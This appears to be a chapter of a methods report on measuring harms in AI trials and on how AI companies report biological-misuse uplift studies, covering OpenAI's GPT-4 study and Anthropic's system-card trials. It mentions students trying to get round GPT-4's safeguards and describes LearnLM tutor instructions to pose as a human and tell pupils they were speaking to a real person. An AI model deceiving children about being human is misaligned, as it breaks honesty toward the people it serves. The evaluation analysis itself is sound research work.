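To volunteer a complaint, a participant has to notice the problem, connect it with the study, think it worth mentioning and know whom to tell. Some people stop at one of these steps, so researchers who wait for complaints usually find fewer harms than those who ask every participant.

Waiting for participants to report harms can also distort the comparison between arms. Suppose each arm has 100 people and 20 in each become distressed. People in the AI arm have a contact for technical problems, so half of those distressed mention it, while only a quarter do in the control arm. The researchers would record ten cases in the AI arm and five in the control arm, and might conclude that AI doubles distress. If people in the AI arm took their complaints to the chatbot instead of the staff, the researchers would undercount distress in that arm relative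 to the control arm.

Even when researchers ask every participant about harms, they will miss the ones that participants don't notice, so they also need to test participants or time their work. A questionnaire would have missed both the lower exam scores in Turkey and the slowdown in METR's first trial. Complaints that participants volunteer are still useful for finding harms that nobody thought to ask about.

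In a randomized trial, researchers can count every event in both arms and compare the counts. This is better than deciding case by case which events the AI caused, because those decisions are difficult and someone who knows the participant's arm may be biased. Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues (2022), in *Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials*, reserve the term "adverse reaction" for events attributed to the treatment.

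### Loneliness and dependence as main outcomes

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial whose main outcomes were possible harms. The researchers, seven at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and four at OpenAI, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The final sample included 981 people. Each was randomly assigned to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. The researchers used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive or "problematic" use.

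By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialized slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, as the researchers acknowledge. The trial can compare one kind of chatbot with another, but it can't show whether using ChatGPT makes people more or less lonely than not using it.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month might both talk to a chatbot more and feel lonelier. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, which only partly deals with this problem. In one heading they write that daily use "impacts" loneliness, but "correlated", the word they use in their abstract, is more accurate.

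The comparison between voice and text does use the random assignment. With daily use held constant, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those with text. However, they talked for longer, averaging 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one, against 4.4 with text. If a pleasant voice keeps people talking, the extra minutes are part of its effect, and holding use constant removes that part. This adjustment can also introduce bias, because people who talk to a text chatbot for six minutes may differ from those who talk to a voice for six minutes. A company deciding whether to launch a voice would want the comparison between arms without adjustment for use.

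The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after participants had used the chatbot for a week. Their main model adjusts for those scores as if they were starting levels. If one version had made people dependent within a few days, the adjustment would hide much of that harm.

Averages can also hide a few people who do very badly. With about 109 people in a condition, a rise of 0.05 points in average dependence could mean that everyone became slightly more dependent, or that three people rose by nearly two points each on the five-point scale and nobody else changed. The second case is much more worrying, and researchers can tell the two apart by setting a threshold for concern in advance and reporting how many people in each arm cross it. They should also report who left and why, since someone who quit because the conversations upset them would probably be missing from the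 final 981.

### What an audit of messages can find

Fang and colleagues also used AI models to classify the chatbot's messages. The text version showed empathy in 47% of its messages on average, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. It ignored the user's boundaries in 3% of messages, compared with 14% for the engaging voice. Text users still ended up slightly lonelier and more dependent, at least in the comparison that holds use constant, even though text would probably have looked like the least harmful version from the messages alone. Good messages are therefore weak evidence that users are doing well.

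*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in which the evidence on safety came mainly from messages. The trial included 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. Eedi runs an online mathematics platform, and LearnLM is a Google model adapted for teaching. When pupils got a question wrong, 91 of them received a pre-written hint and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor alone or LearnLM with a human tutor who approved, edited or replaced every message before the pupil saw it.

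LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors approved 2,691 unchanged. After the trial, tutors reviewed the drafts and found no harmful content and five factual errors, which the paper reports as 0.1% of all 3,617. But the paper describes this review only for the 926 drafts that tutors had changed, and five errors in 926 drafts is a rate of 0.5%.

The choice between these denominators depends on how much one trusts the tutors' first reading. A tutor is very unlikely to approve an abusive message to a child, so zero in 3,617 is a reasonable count for harmful content. An algebra error is easier to miss, especially when a tutor is watching several chats at once, and most tutors named supporting several pupils at a time as LearnLM's most useful feature. Any errors they missed would be among the 2,691 approved messages, so the five errors are only those the tutors caught, and nobody knows how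 many others reached pupils. A second tutor could estimate this number by checking a random sample of approved messages.

The researchers measured effects on pupils' learning as well as looking at messages, so a large loss of learning would have shown up in their results. Pupils answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time after a LearnLM session, 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4.

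Frustration is harder to find in the results. Tutors made 44% of their edits, or about 410, to adjust the pace of the conversation and avoid frustrating the pupil. One tutor said that pupils quite often got frustrated and lost all interest in the question. The researchers treat this as a lesson about teaching style, but it is also an unwanted effect that they could have counted in both kinds of session. Pupils could cancel a chat at any time, so it would be informative to compare cancellations with and without LearnLM, but the main text doesn't. Only 27 of the 165 pupils answered the survey at the end, and those who had lost patience were probably less likely to respond.

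The word "safely" in the title also needs a caveat, because a qualified teacher supervised the model's exchanges with every pupil. The evidence supports using LearnLM with that supervision, but provides much less information about what would happen if a school let pupils use it alone.

### Following patients in Kenya

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) looked for harms more thoroughly in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They ran their trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. They randomly assigned 52 of 103 officers to receive a GPT-4o-based assistant that checked their notes during the consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal.

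The primary outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, included harms. It covered patients who came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or had an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who didn't know which arm each patient was in phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two doctors from an independent panel then judged each reported event, also without knowing the arm. The table gives the main results. An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with AI.

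| Outcome | AI arm | Control arm | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospitalization | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Classified as at risk of diabetes | 1,447 of 2,904 (50%) | 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) |
| Lost to follow-up | 61 | 29 | Not applicable |

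Treatment failure was slightly more common in the AI arm (2.2% against 2.0%), yet the odds ratio favours AI, probably because the two arms had different proportions of their patients at each clinic. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have more failures than others, the raw percentages combine the effect of AI with differences between clinics. A reader who sees only those percentages could easily conclude that AI did harm. The adjusted analysis accounts for the clinic differences, and its estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. Its overall estimate is better than the raw comparison and ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

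Few patients were missing, 61 in the AI arm and 29 in the control arm, but treatment failures were so rare that even these few could affect the comparison. In the very unlikely case that treatment failed for all the missing patients in the AI arm and none in the control arm, the failure rates would be 3.4% with AI and 2.0% without. If it failed for a fifth of the missing patients in each arm, which is ten times the usual rate, the rates would be 2.4% and 2.1%, close to the published ones.

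The result for deaths and hospitalizations is much less certain. The interval ranges from a 70% reduction in the odds with AI to almost a doubling. Agweyu and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that the assistance "was safe", and the word "safe" also appears in the University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In their discussion, however, they warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms, and that finding no difference between the arms is not evidence that they were equally safe. Later simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

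To show that a tool is not appreciably more harmful, researchers have to decide before the trial on the largest increase in harm they would accept, then show that the confidence interval excludes it. Agweyu and colleagues set no such limit. Their results would have met a limit of two extra treatment failures per 1,000, so the trial is fairly reassuring about treatment failure. It is not reassuring about death or hospitalization, although reviewers judged that the assistant caused none of the serious events.

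The expert panel also checked 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. This audit has a gap like the one in the tutoring trial. It covers only red signals, but a dangerous mistake might come with a green signal that reassures the clinician. The calls to patients partly fill this gap, because a missed diagnosis can count as a treatment failure whatever colour the clinician saw.

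In the same audit, officers fully followed the red-signal advice in only 19.5% of cases, and the panel considered their decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6%. Since the panel rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, the officers' main mistake was probably ignoring good advice, which a trial that measured only overreliance would have missed.

### When nobody is harmed in a small trial

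Suppose researchers follow n people and see no events. If the true rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

Even if Hong and colleagues had reported no accidents among the 77 people in the AI arm of the Boston wet-lab trial, the upper limit would be 3.8% (3.9% by the shortcut). If the true accident rate were one person in 26, about one in 20 groups of this size would still record no accidents. The table gives the limit for groups of different sizes, but only the two rows for message drafts describe an actual finding of zero.

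| Group | Number | 95% upper limit if no events occur |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils offered tutoring, Eedi and Google | 74 | 4.0% |
| AI arm, Boston wet lab | 77 | 3.8% |
| Drafts that tutors changed, Eedi and Google | 926 | 0.32% |
| All participants, MIT and OpenAI | 981 | 0.30% |
| All drafts, Eedi and Google | 3,617 | 0.08% |
| AI arm, Kenyan clinics | 4,693 | 0.06% |

If a million people used the product, a limit of 3.8% would allow for up to 38,000 cases. The formula assumes that events are independent and that the researchers find all of them. Messages in one conversation tend to go wrong together, so the real limits for drafts are somewhat higher. If researchers wait for complaints and hear about only a quarter of the events, the limit for 77 people rises from 3.8% to about 15%.

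Both arms can have zero events even when their risks differ. If AI caused a harm in one person in 50, the trial, with 77 people in each arm, would still have a 21% chance of recording no cases of it.

### Harms in offices and schools

Researchers who study office work or lessons can't just reuse a drug trial's list of adverse events. The trials described so far suggest five kinds of harm that these researchers could define and measure.

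| Harm | Possible definition | Way to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Doing worse than the control arm at a task without AI | The same unassisted test for both arms, repeated weeks later |
| Undetected errors | Mistakes in work that someone has already accepted | A blinded expert rechecks a random sample from each arm |
| Overreliance | Accepting AI advice that is wrong | The share of wrong suggestions that people follow |
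| Extra work for others | Time that colleagues spend checking or repairing work | Reviewers' time, recorded by arm |
| Distress | A score above a level fixed in advance | The same questionnaire for both arms, before first use and later |

All of these harms except overreliance on AI also occur without AI (people make spreadsheet errors on their own, for example), so the counts mean little without a control arm. The Kenyan trial shows why it helps to record both the good advice people reject and the bad advice they accept.

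In the productivity experiments, most of the evidence of harm comes from ordinary outcomes that got worse, such as the losses among struggling Kenyan businesses and the failed builds at Accenture. Researchers could detect these harms without a special search for adverse events, as long as they tested for changes in both directions.

This approach works when the harm is the opposite of the hoped-for benefit and falls on the person using the AI, but not when it falls on someone else. If a developer saves an hour by submitting code that takes a colleague two extra hours to review, an experiment that measures only the developer will record a gain. Experiments that count pull requests are especially prone to this error because each extra pull request gives someone more to read.

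### Harms caused by the study itself

A harm that comes from taking part in a trial affects both arms, so comparing them can't reveal it. This matters most in studies of misuse. By the end of the wet-lab trial, 95 of the 153 novices had succeeded at cell culture, including 42 in the internet arm. Cell culture is an ordinary skill, and an ethics board had approved the trial, but a study with a more dangerous task could leave people in both arms more capable of causing harm. Readers need the number of people who reached each stage to judge that risk, even if the difference between the arms is zero.

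Researchers can substitute harmless materials, screen participants before assigning them to groups, and prevent anyone from practising a complete dangerous procedure. They should report how they screened people and how many they turned away. They should also report what participants were allowed to keep, since a chat history containing correct laboratory advice remains useful after the study ends.

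Publication creates a separate risk, because a working protocol, a transcript of good advice, or a precise account of which step a model made easier could help an attacker. The number of people in each arm who had accidents or withdrew would rarely help an attacker. Security can therefore justify removing parts of a report, but it is a poor reason to leave out harms to participants.

Studies of everyday AI use can also create ethical problems. In the tutoring trial, LearnLM's standing instructions were to use a human name and not to reveal that it was a bot. They included a sample reply reminding rude pupils that they were speaking to a real person. The deception was not complete, because a real tutor approved each message and the researchers had told pupils that tutors might use AI. An ethics committee should still consider such instructions carefully when the participants are 13. The committee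 that approved the trial was at Google DeepMind, part of the company that made the model.

The Kenyan researchers had approval from an outside ethics committee and permission from local and national authorities, although the country's medical device regulator decided that the assistant was outside its remit. They also had an independent monitoring board, which reviewed harms after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing or stopping the trial. A chatbot trial could do the same, checking distress scores after the first week and withdrawing any version that appears to make people worse.

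## The AI companies' own misuse studies: results published without the trial

In a misuse study, any improvement in participants' performance is the harm researchers are looking for. AI companies run these studies to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be, and they often publish the results in a page or two of a much longer document. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is an early and unusually full account of a study testing whether GPT-4 gave people better access to information about biological threats than the internet alone.

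OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and half to use the internet plus GPT-4. Each person worked alone on five written tasks for up to five hours. Outside specialists scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing who had used the model. The company also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

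With GPT-4, the experts scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 higher on completeness. The students scored 0.25 higher on accuracy and 0.41 higher on completeness. GPT-4 did not make either group faster. After correcting for multiple testing, OpenAI found no statistically significant differences and concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, so the experts' larger gain does not show that AI helps experts more. The experts' research version answered dangerous questions directly, while the students spent some of their time trying to get round the standard version's safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'.

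### The dispute over the correction

Five measures, five tasks and two groups of people give 50 comparisons. OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction but does not state how many tests it counted. Correcting for all 50 would lower the significance threshold from 5% to 0.1%. In a footnote, OpenAI says that "this difference" in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction. It does not specify whether the difference is the one for the experts or the students.

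Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction. He said it suits researchers who try many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas the obvious question here was whether AI made people more accurate. He also counted the experts who scored at least 8 out of 10. The AI arm had more of them on all five tasks, which would happen once in 32 times if each task were a coin flip. On one task, 4 of 25 experts reached that score with AI and 1 of 25 did without it.

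Marcus is right that total accuracy was the natural main outcome, but these extra calculations are weak. The same 50 people did all five tasks, so if the AI arm happened to include slightly better biologists, it could easily lead on every task. If AI made no difference, a gap of at least four to one in its favour would still occur about 17% of the time. OpenAI also mentions no pre-registration, and a correction guards against choosing an outcome such as total accuracy afterwards because it gives a significant result. Marcus recommended a larger follow-up with a single pre-registered test, which would avoid this argument.

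He also complained that OpenAI had not named its statistical test. The appendix names one-sided t-tests and a second method, so either he overlooked them or OpenAI added them later. OpenAI does not appear to have answered him publicly, but it had already acknowledged in its report that the study could detect only very large effects, and that false negatives may do far more harm than false positives in this kind of research.

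The scoring may also have hidden some of AI's benefit. As Walsh (2024) explains in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, even if those were correct. So someone who found most of the answer with AI could score about the same as someone who found none of it.

### When a false alarm is the cheaper mistake

A false positive in a trial of an office tool leads a company to buy software that doesn't work, while one in a misuse study leads a developer to add safeguards that a model doesn't need. A false negative in a misuse study could lead the developer to release a dangerous model without those safeguards. A multiplicity correction reduces false positives but increases false negatives, which may be a bad tradeoff in misuse studies.

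Suppose a trial has 25 people in each arm, and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI raises scores by 0.7 standard deviations and a 90% chance that it has no effect. The table compares three significance thresholds, with the loss from a false alarm set to 1.

| Threshold (one-sided) | Chance of missing a real effect | Expected cost if a miss costs 1 | Expected cost if a miss costs 100 |
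|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 21% | 0.07 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% (Bonferroni for 50 tests) | 77% | 0.08 | 7.7 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the usual 5% threshold is the best of the three. Once a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm, 20% is better than 5%. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the Bonferroni threshold is by far the worst.

Dropping corrections altogether would instead cause too many false alarms. With 50 tests at the 5% level, a harmless model would produce 2.5 on average, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. A better solution is to name one primary outcome and ask which dangerous effects the data can exclude. A confidence interval that lies entirely below a dangerous level of uplift gives a developer some reassurance, which a P value above 5% from a small trial does not.

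### Uplift trials in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic starts from this question in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In what it calls a rule-out evaluation, the model has to score low enough to show that it lacks a dangerous ability. If Anthropic cannot rule the ability out, it may apply stronger safeguards as a precaution.

Anthropic grades dangers by AI Safety Level, or ASL. The ASL-3 threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-4 concerns models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes.

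The Claude 4 card includes a trial in which participants wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a harder trial, in which PhD-level experts worked out a virology laboratory protocol.

| Feature | Planning trial (Claude 4 card) | Virology trial (Opus 4.5 card) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Groups of 8–10 outside contractors | PhD-level experts |
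| Control condition | Basic internet resources | Internet only |
| AI arms | The same, plus Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 without safeguards | Access to Opus 4.5 |
| Duration | Up to 2 days | 4 days |
| Scoring | Deloitte graded plans with a rubric | Rubric by Deloitte, plus a count of up to 18 critical failures |
| Control score | 25% ± 13% | Not in the text |
| AI score | Opus 4: 63% ± 13%; Sonnet 4: 42% ± 11% | 66.8% |
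| Uplift ratio | Opus 4: 2.53; Sonnet 4: 1.70 | 1.97 |
| Interval for the ratio | Not in the text | Not in the text |
| Threshold | Acceptable risk up to 2.8; significant additional risk from 5 | Above 2, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures on average |
| Also missing from the text | Whether assignment was random, dropouts, grader blinding, meaning of "±" | Number of participants, whether assignment was random, dropouts, grader blinding |

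Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out ASL-3. The company also had worrying results from other tests, and it released the model with the stronger safeguards. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the decision as "precautionary and provisional". Unlike OpenAI, which had treated an uncertain result as a reason not to claim a risk, Anthropic responded to one with more protection.

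The result's uncertainty depends on what "±" means. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the two ratios under three common meanings, assuming nine people in each group.

| Meaning of "±" | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between participants | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Half the width of a 95% confidence interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

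All three intervals for Opus 4 include 2.8, so Anthropic was right not to rule out the danger. For Sonnet 4, the interval excludes 2.8 only if "±" is a standard deviation. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 with the lighter ASL-2 safeguards, based partly on other evidence such as red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model. But it discloses that participants used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable, which makes the low ratio less reassuring. If Anthropic defined "±", readers could tell how much the trial contributed to the decision.

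The virology result was even closer to its threshold. A score of 66.8% and a ratio of 1.97 imply that the control group averaged about 33.9%. If it had averaged less than 33.4%, the ratio would have passed 2. With groups as small as those in the planning trial, a difference of half a percentage point could easily arise by chance.

Anthropic calls this threshold highly conservative, because even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and participants using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8. The argument is reasonable, and the result missed the other threshold, of 4.5 failures, by a wider margin. Anthropic describes the thresholds as pre-registered but does not say where or when, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

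### Later models

Anthropic does not run a new human uplift trial for every release. According to its *Claude 4.1 System Card*, it ran only automated tests on Claude Opus 4.1, a small upgrade, and no human uplift trials. The contents list of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card includes two human uplift trials, one on creative biology and one on a virology protocol.

In *RSP Evaluations*, hugobowne summarizes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from 2026. The summary reports an average of 4.3 critical failures in the virology trial, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. If Anthropic was still counting up to 18 failures, 4.3 is below the 4.5 that it had earlier called an important signal of increasing capability. The summary also says that nobody produced a complete protocol. Its figures need some caution, since it gives 5.6 failures for Opus 4.5 and Anthropic's own card gives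 5.8. By either figure, participants did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, which suggests that chance or changes in the trial can matter as much as the model.

Anthropic's two later cards place more weight on comparisons between models. Anthropic concludes in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Comparing models saves effort, but any weakness in the evidence about the stronger model carries over to the conclusions about the weaker one.

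Other companies had published less. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists such a trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI's entry is "None" despite the company's 2024 study, so the comparison presumably covers only more recent models.

### Why a ratio needs its base rate

The same uplift ratio can describe very different dangers.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
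|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 2.5 | 30 |
| 30% | 75% | 2.5 | 450 |

A policymaker who hears only "2.5-fold" cannot tell which row applies. Small trials also cannot measure the first row. With ten people in the control arm and a true success rate of 2%, there is an 82% chance that nobody succeeds, which would leave the ratio undefined.

The highest possible ratio also depends on the control group's score. In Anthropic's planning trial, the control group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score with AI would have given a ratio of only 4, below the 5-fold level that Anthropic associates with significant additional risk. The company gives an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but doesn't define the term. If raw uplift means the difference between the two groups' scores, the trial could not have reached this threshold either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. The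 trial could have reached it only if raw uplift means the AI group's own score.

Anything that helps the control group lowers the ratio. In the virology trials, both the AI-assisted group and the control group had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four days in the Opus 4.5 trial.

| Model | AI score | Control score implied by the ratio | Uplift ratio | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3% | 31% | 1.32 | 9.57 |
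| Claude Opus 4 | 49.8% | 27% | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | 34% | 1.97 | 5.8 |

From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the AI group's score rose by 34%, but its ratio to the control group's score rose by 8%. Anthropic is right to compare each AI group with a control group that had the same amount of time, but readers also need the scores themselves because someone planning an attack may have months. As ordinary search engines add AI features, the control group may improve further and the ratio may fall, even if the help available to an attacker keeps growing.

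A score of 63% is a share of the points on a rubric, not a 63% chance of success. Every participant in the planning trial had at least one critical failure, so perhaps nobody in either group wrote a workable plan. The ratio of 2.53 compares rubric scores, whereas the Boston wet-lab trial counted people who completed the tasks.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for how system cards and similar documents should report tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point for each it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

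| Group of criteria | Examples of what a company should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test concerns, and the scores that would rule it in or out |
| Test construction and grading | The number of questions, who graded the answers, and how often graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | The exact model version, active safeguards, and how testers drew out its abilities |
| Model performance | Average or best scores, with a measure of uncertainty |
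| Baseline performance | Human scores on the same test, and how the company recruited those people |
| Interpretation | What would overturn the conclusion, disagreements among reviewers, and the time they had before release |

STREAM's first version is mainly for benchmarks, in which a model answers questions or completes tasks by itself, and it does not set a standard for human uplift studies. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the criteria to matter for uplift studies as well, but warn that meeting them is not sufficient and that some may need adapting. An appendix offers preliminary guidance on reporting uplift studies.

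None of STREAM's 28 criteria concerns random assignment, dropouts, or AI use in the control arm. A company could therefore earn full marks for its report of an uplift trial without mentioning that half of one arm had dropped out. Like CONSORT, STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a poor test can score well.

The reports on Anthropic's trials would still be better if they met several more criteria. Readers have little reason to trust a measure of uncertainty if they don't know what it measures, and agreement between graders is important when the outcome is a score for a long written plan. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample text on thresholds, the company names the outside body with which it pre-registered those thresholds. They also cite Anthropic's planning trial as an example of a test that could be valuable, but is less valuable if outsiders cannot scrutinise the method.

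A company has to put all the required information in one document, because STREAM gives no credit for details published elsewhere. Under this rule, a reader would not need the Opus 4.5 card to learn how Opus 4 performed in virology.

### What a company can safely publish

In a misuse study, even the task descriptions and scoring rubric could help an attacker, since the rubric contains the right answers. OpenAI kept its rubric and task list private, and chose tasks that nobody could combine into a method for making a specific weapon. It also limited the number of participants, partly so that fewer people would see dangerous information.

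Readers need enough detail to tell a real difference from one produced by a badly run comparison. Paskov and colleagues cite Anthropic as a developer that has, for safety reasons, published uplift results without key details of the method. They tried repeatedly to recruit researchers from AI companies, but only one of the 16 people they interviewed worked at one. They think restrictions on disclosure probably explain this. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complains that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's on Opus 4.5 both mention tests without giving the results, though he finds Anthropic's far more detailed.

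Security concerns apply to some items on the CONSORT checklist much more than to others.

| Item | Safe to publish in most cases | May need to stay confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Participant flow | People assigned, lost and analysed in each arm | Nothing |
| Registration | The date, who holds the plan, and any later changes | Task descriptions in the plan |
| Assignment and blinding | How chance decided the arms, and who knew the result | Nothing |
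| Participants | Education, experience and recruitment | Names and identifying details |
| AI system | Version, dates of use, and whether safeguards were on | Ways around the safeguards |
| Outcome | Type of task, scale, graders and their agreement | Exact tasks, rubric and answers |
| Results | Overall scores in each arm, with intervals | Results that reveal which obstacle AI removes |
| Harms to participants | Number and general type in each arm | Technical details of a dangerous accident |

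The overall result is the hardest of these to judge. Reporting a large uplift could attract people who had not thought of using the model, but it is also what governments and the public most need to know. Anthropic has already published average scores for its trials, so adding the number of participants would create almost no further danger and make the scores much easier to interpret.

OpenAI's 2024 study shows that much of this is practical. The company didn't release its full set of tasks, but it published the size of each group, the GPT-4 version, how the graders worked, how often the models refused, and how many people ran out of time.

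The case for withholding trade secrets is weaker. A method for getting better answers out of a model may have commercial value, but the number of people who quit a trial does not. A company also has a financial interest in hiding an unwelcome result. Walsh notes that a perceived conflict of interest will persist if companies fund their own studies, but that independent researchers often cannot get unreleased or modified models. Independent studies can also withhold details. In a similar study, the research organisation RAND did not name the two chatbots it tested, so readers cannot tell which products its finding of no significant uplift applies to.

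McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company share the sensitive details it withholds with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the public report. Readers then don't have to rely on the company alone. Under STREAM, a company that does this loses no points for the omission.

Anthropic already shares its complete assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with the outside partners who test its models before release. But its accounts of the planning and virology trials include no statement from those partners about what they read or whether they agreed. Such a statement would be most useful if the partners named the documents they had seen and confirmed the number of participants, the number of dropouts and the main calculation. Deloitte could not be the reviewer for the virology trial, because it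 designed the trial and the rubric.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. It gives the company only general measures and guidance, and Anthropic does not publish the results. This secrecy may be appropriate for nuclear weapons, where even the company doesn't need to see the details, but it leaves the public with no figures to examine.

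## What the reports omit, compared item by item

AI companies can cite security as a reason for some omissions from misuse studies. Researchers who study programmers, pupils and patients rarely have that reason, but their reports have gaps too. The table compares ten studies on eleven items, including the Boston wet-lab trial and the patent-lawyer trial that Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* The table excludes the customer-support study because managers chose who got the AI first rather than assigning it at random.

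"Yes" means the published report covers the item, "Part" means it covers at least some of it, and "No" means it doesn't. A question mark means the cell is undecided, not that the report omits the item. For registration, "Yes" requires a record dated before the data. For harms, "Yes" requires that the researchers planned to look for an unwanted effect and reported the result for each arm.

| Study | Registered first | Primary outcome | Random draw and concealment | Blinded scoring | Flow by arm | Contamination | AI version and dates | Actual use | Planned subgroups | Harms | Data and code |
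|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet lab, Hong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Part |
| METR's first trial, Becker and colleagues | No | Part | Part | n/a | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Part |
| Copilot, Cui and colleagues | No | Part | Part | n/a | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | No | Part | ? |
| Writing tasks, Noy and Zhang | Part | Part | Part | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | ? | ? |
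| Patent lawyers, Autor and colleagues | Part | Part | Part | Yes | Part | ? | ? | ? | Part | Yes | ? |
| Turkish school, Bastani and colleagues | Yes | Part | Part | Part | Part | ? | Part | Yes | ? | Yes | ? |
| ChatGPT and loneliness, Fang and colleagues | ? | Part | Part | n/a | ? | n/a | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | ? |
| Kenyan clinics, Agweyu and colleagues | ? | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | ? | Part | Part | ? | Yes | ? |
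| Biological threats, OpenAI | No | No | Part | Yes | Part | ? | Part | Part | Yes | ? | ? |
| Virology protocol, Anthropic | Part | Part | No | No | No | ? | Part | ? | n/a | ? | No |

### Gaps by item

Registration is the item most often missing entirely. Of the eight studies with an answer in that column, three have no registration from before data collection, and only two clearly have one. Most of the reports also don't name a single primary outcome in advance. Becker and colleagues criticise earlier studies for counting commits or pull requests, because AI can lead people to write longer code or split the same work into more pieces. They avoided this problem by having developers define their tasks before randomization. That stops AI from changing what the researchers count, but it doesn't show readers which analysis was planned.

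Only the wet-lab report fully explains how the researchers kept anyone from influencing the assignments. METR's instructions to its developers cover part of this. Each developer submitted a list of tasks before a staff member divided them between the two conditions, so the developer could not save the easy tasks for one condition. But the instructions don't describe anything like the wet-lab study's public seed, which outsiders can check.

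Researchers report some of the items that AI adds to a trial better. Six of the eight reports with an answer on actual use describe it well, as do all four with an answer on contamination, although five cells in the contamination column are open. A likely reason is that software records its use automatically, whereas researchers have to plan in advance to count the people who leave each arm and ask them why.

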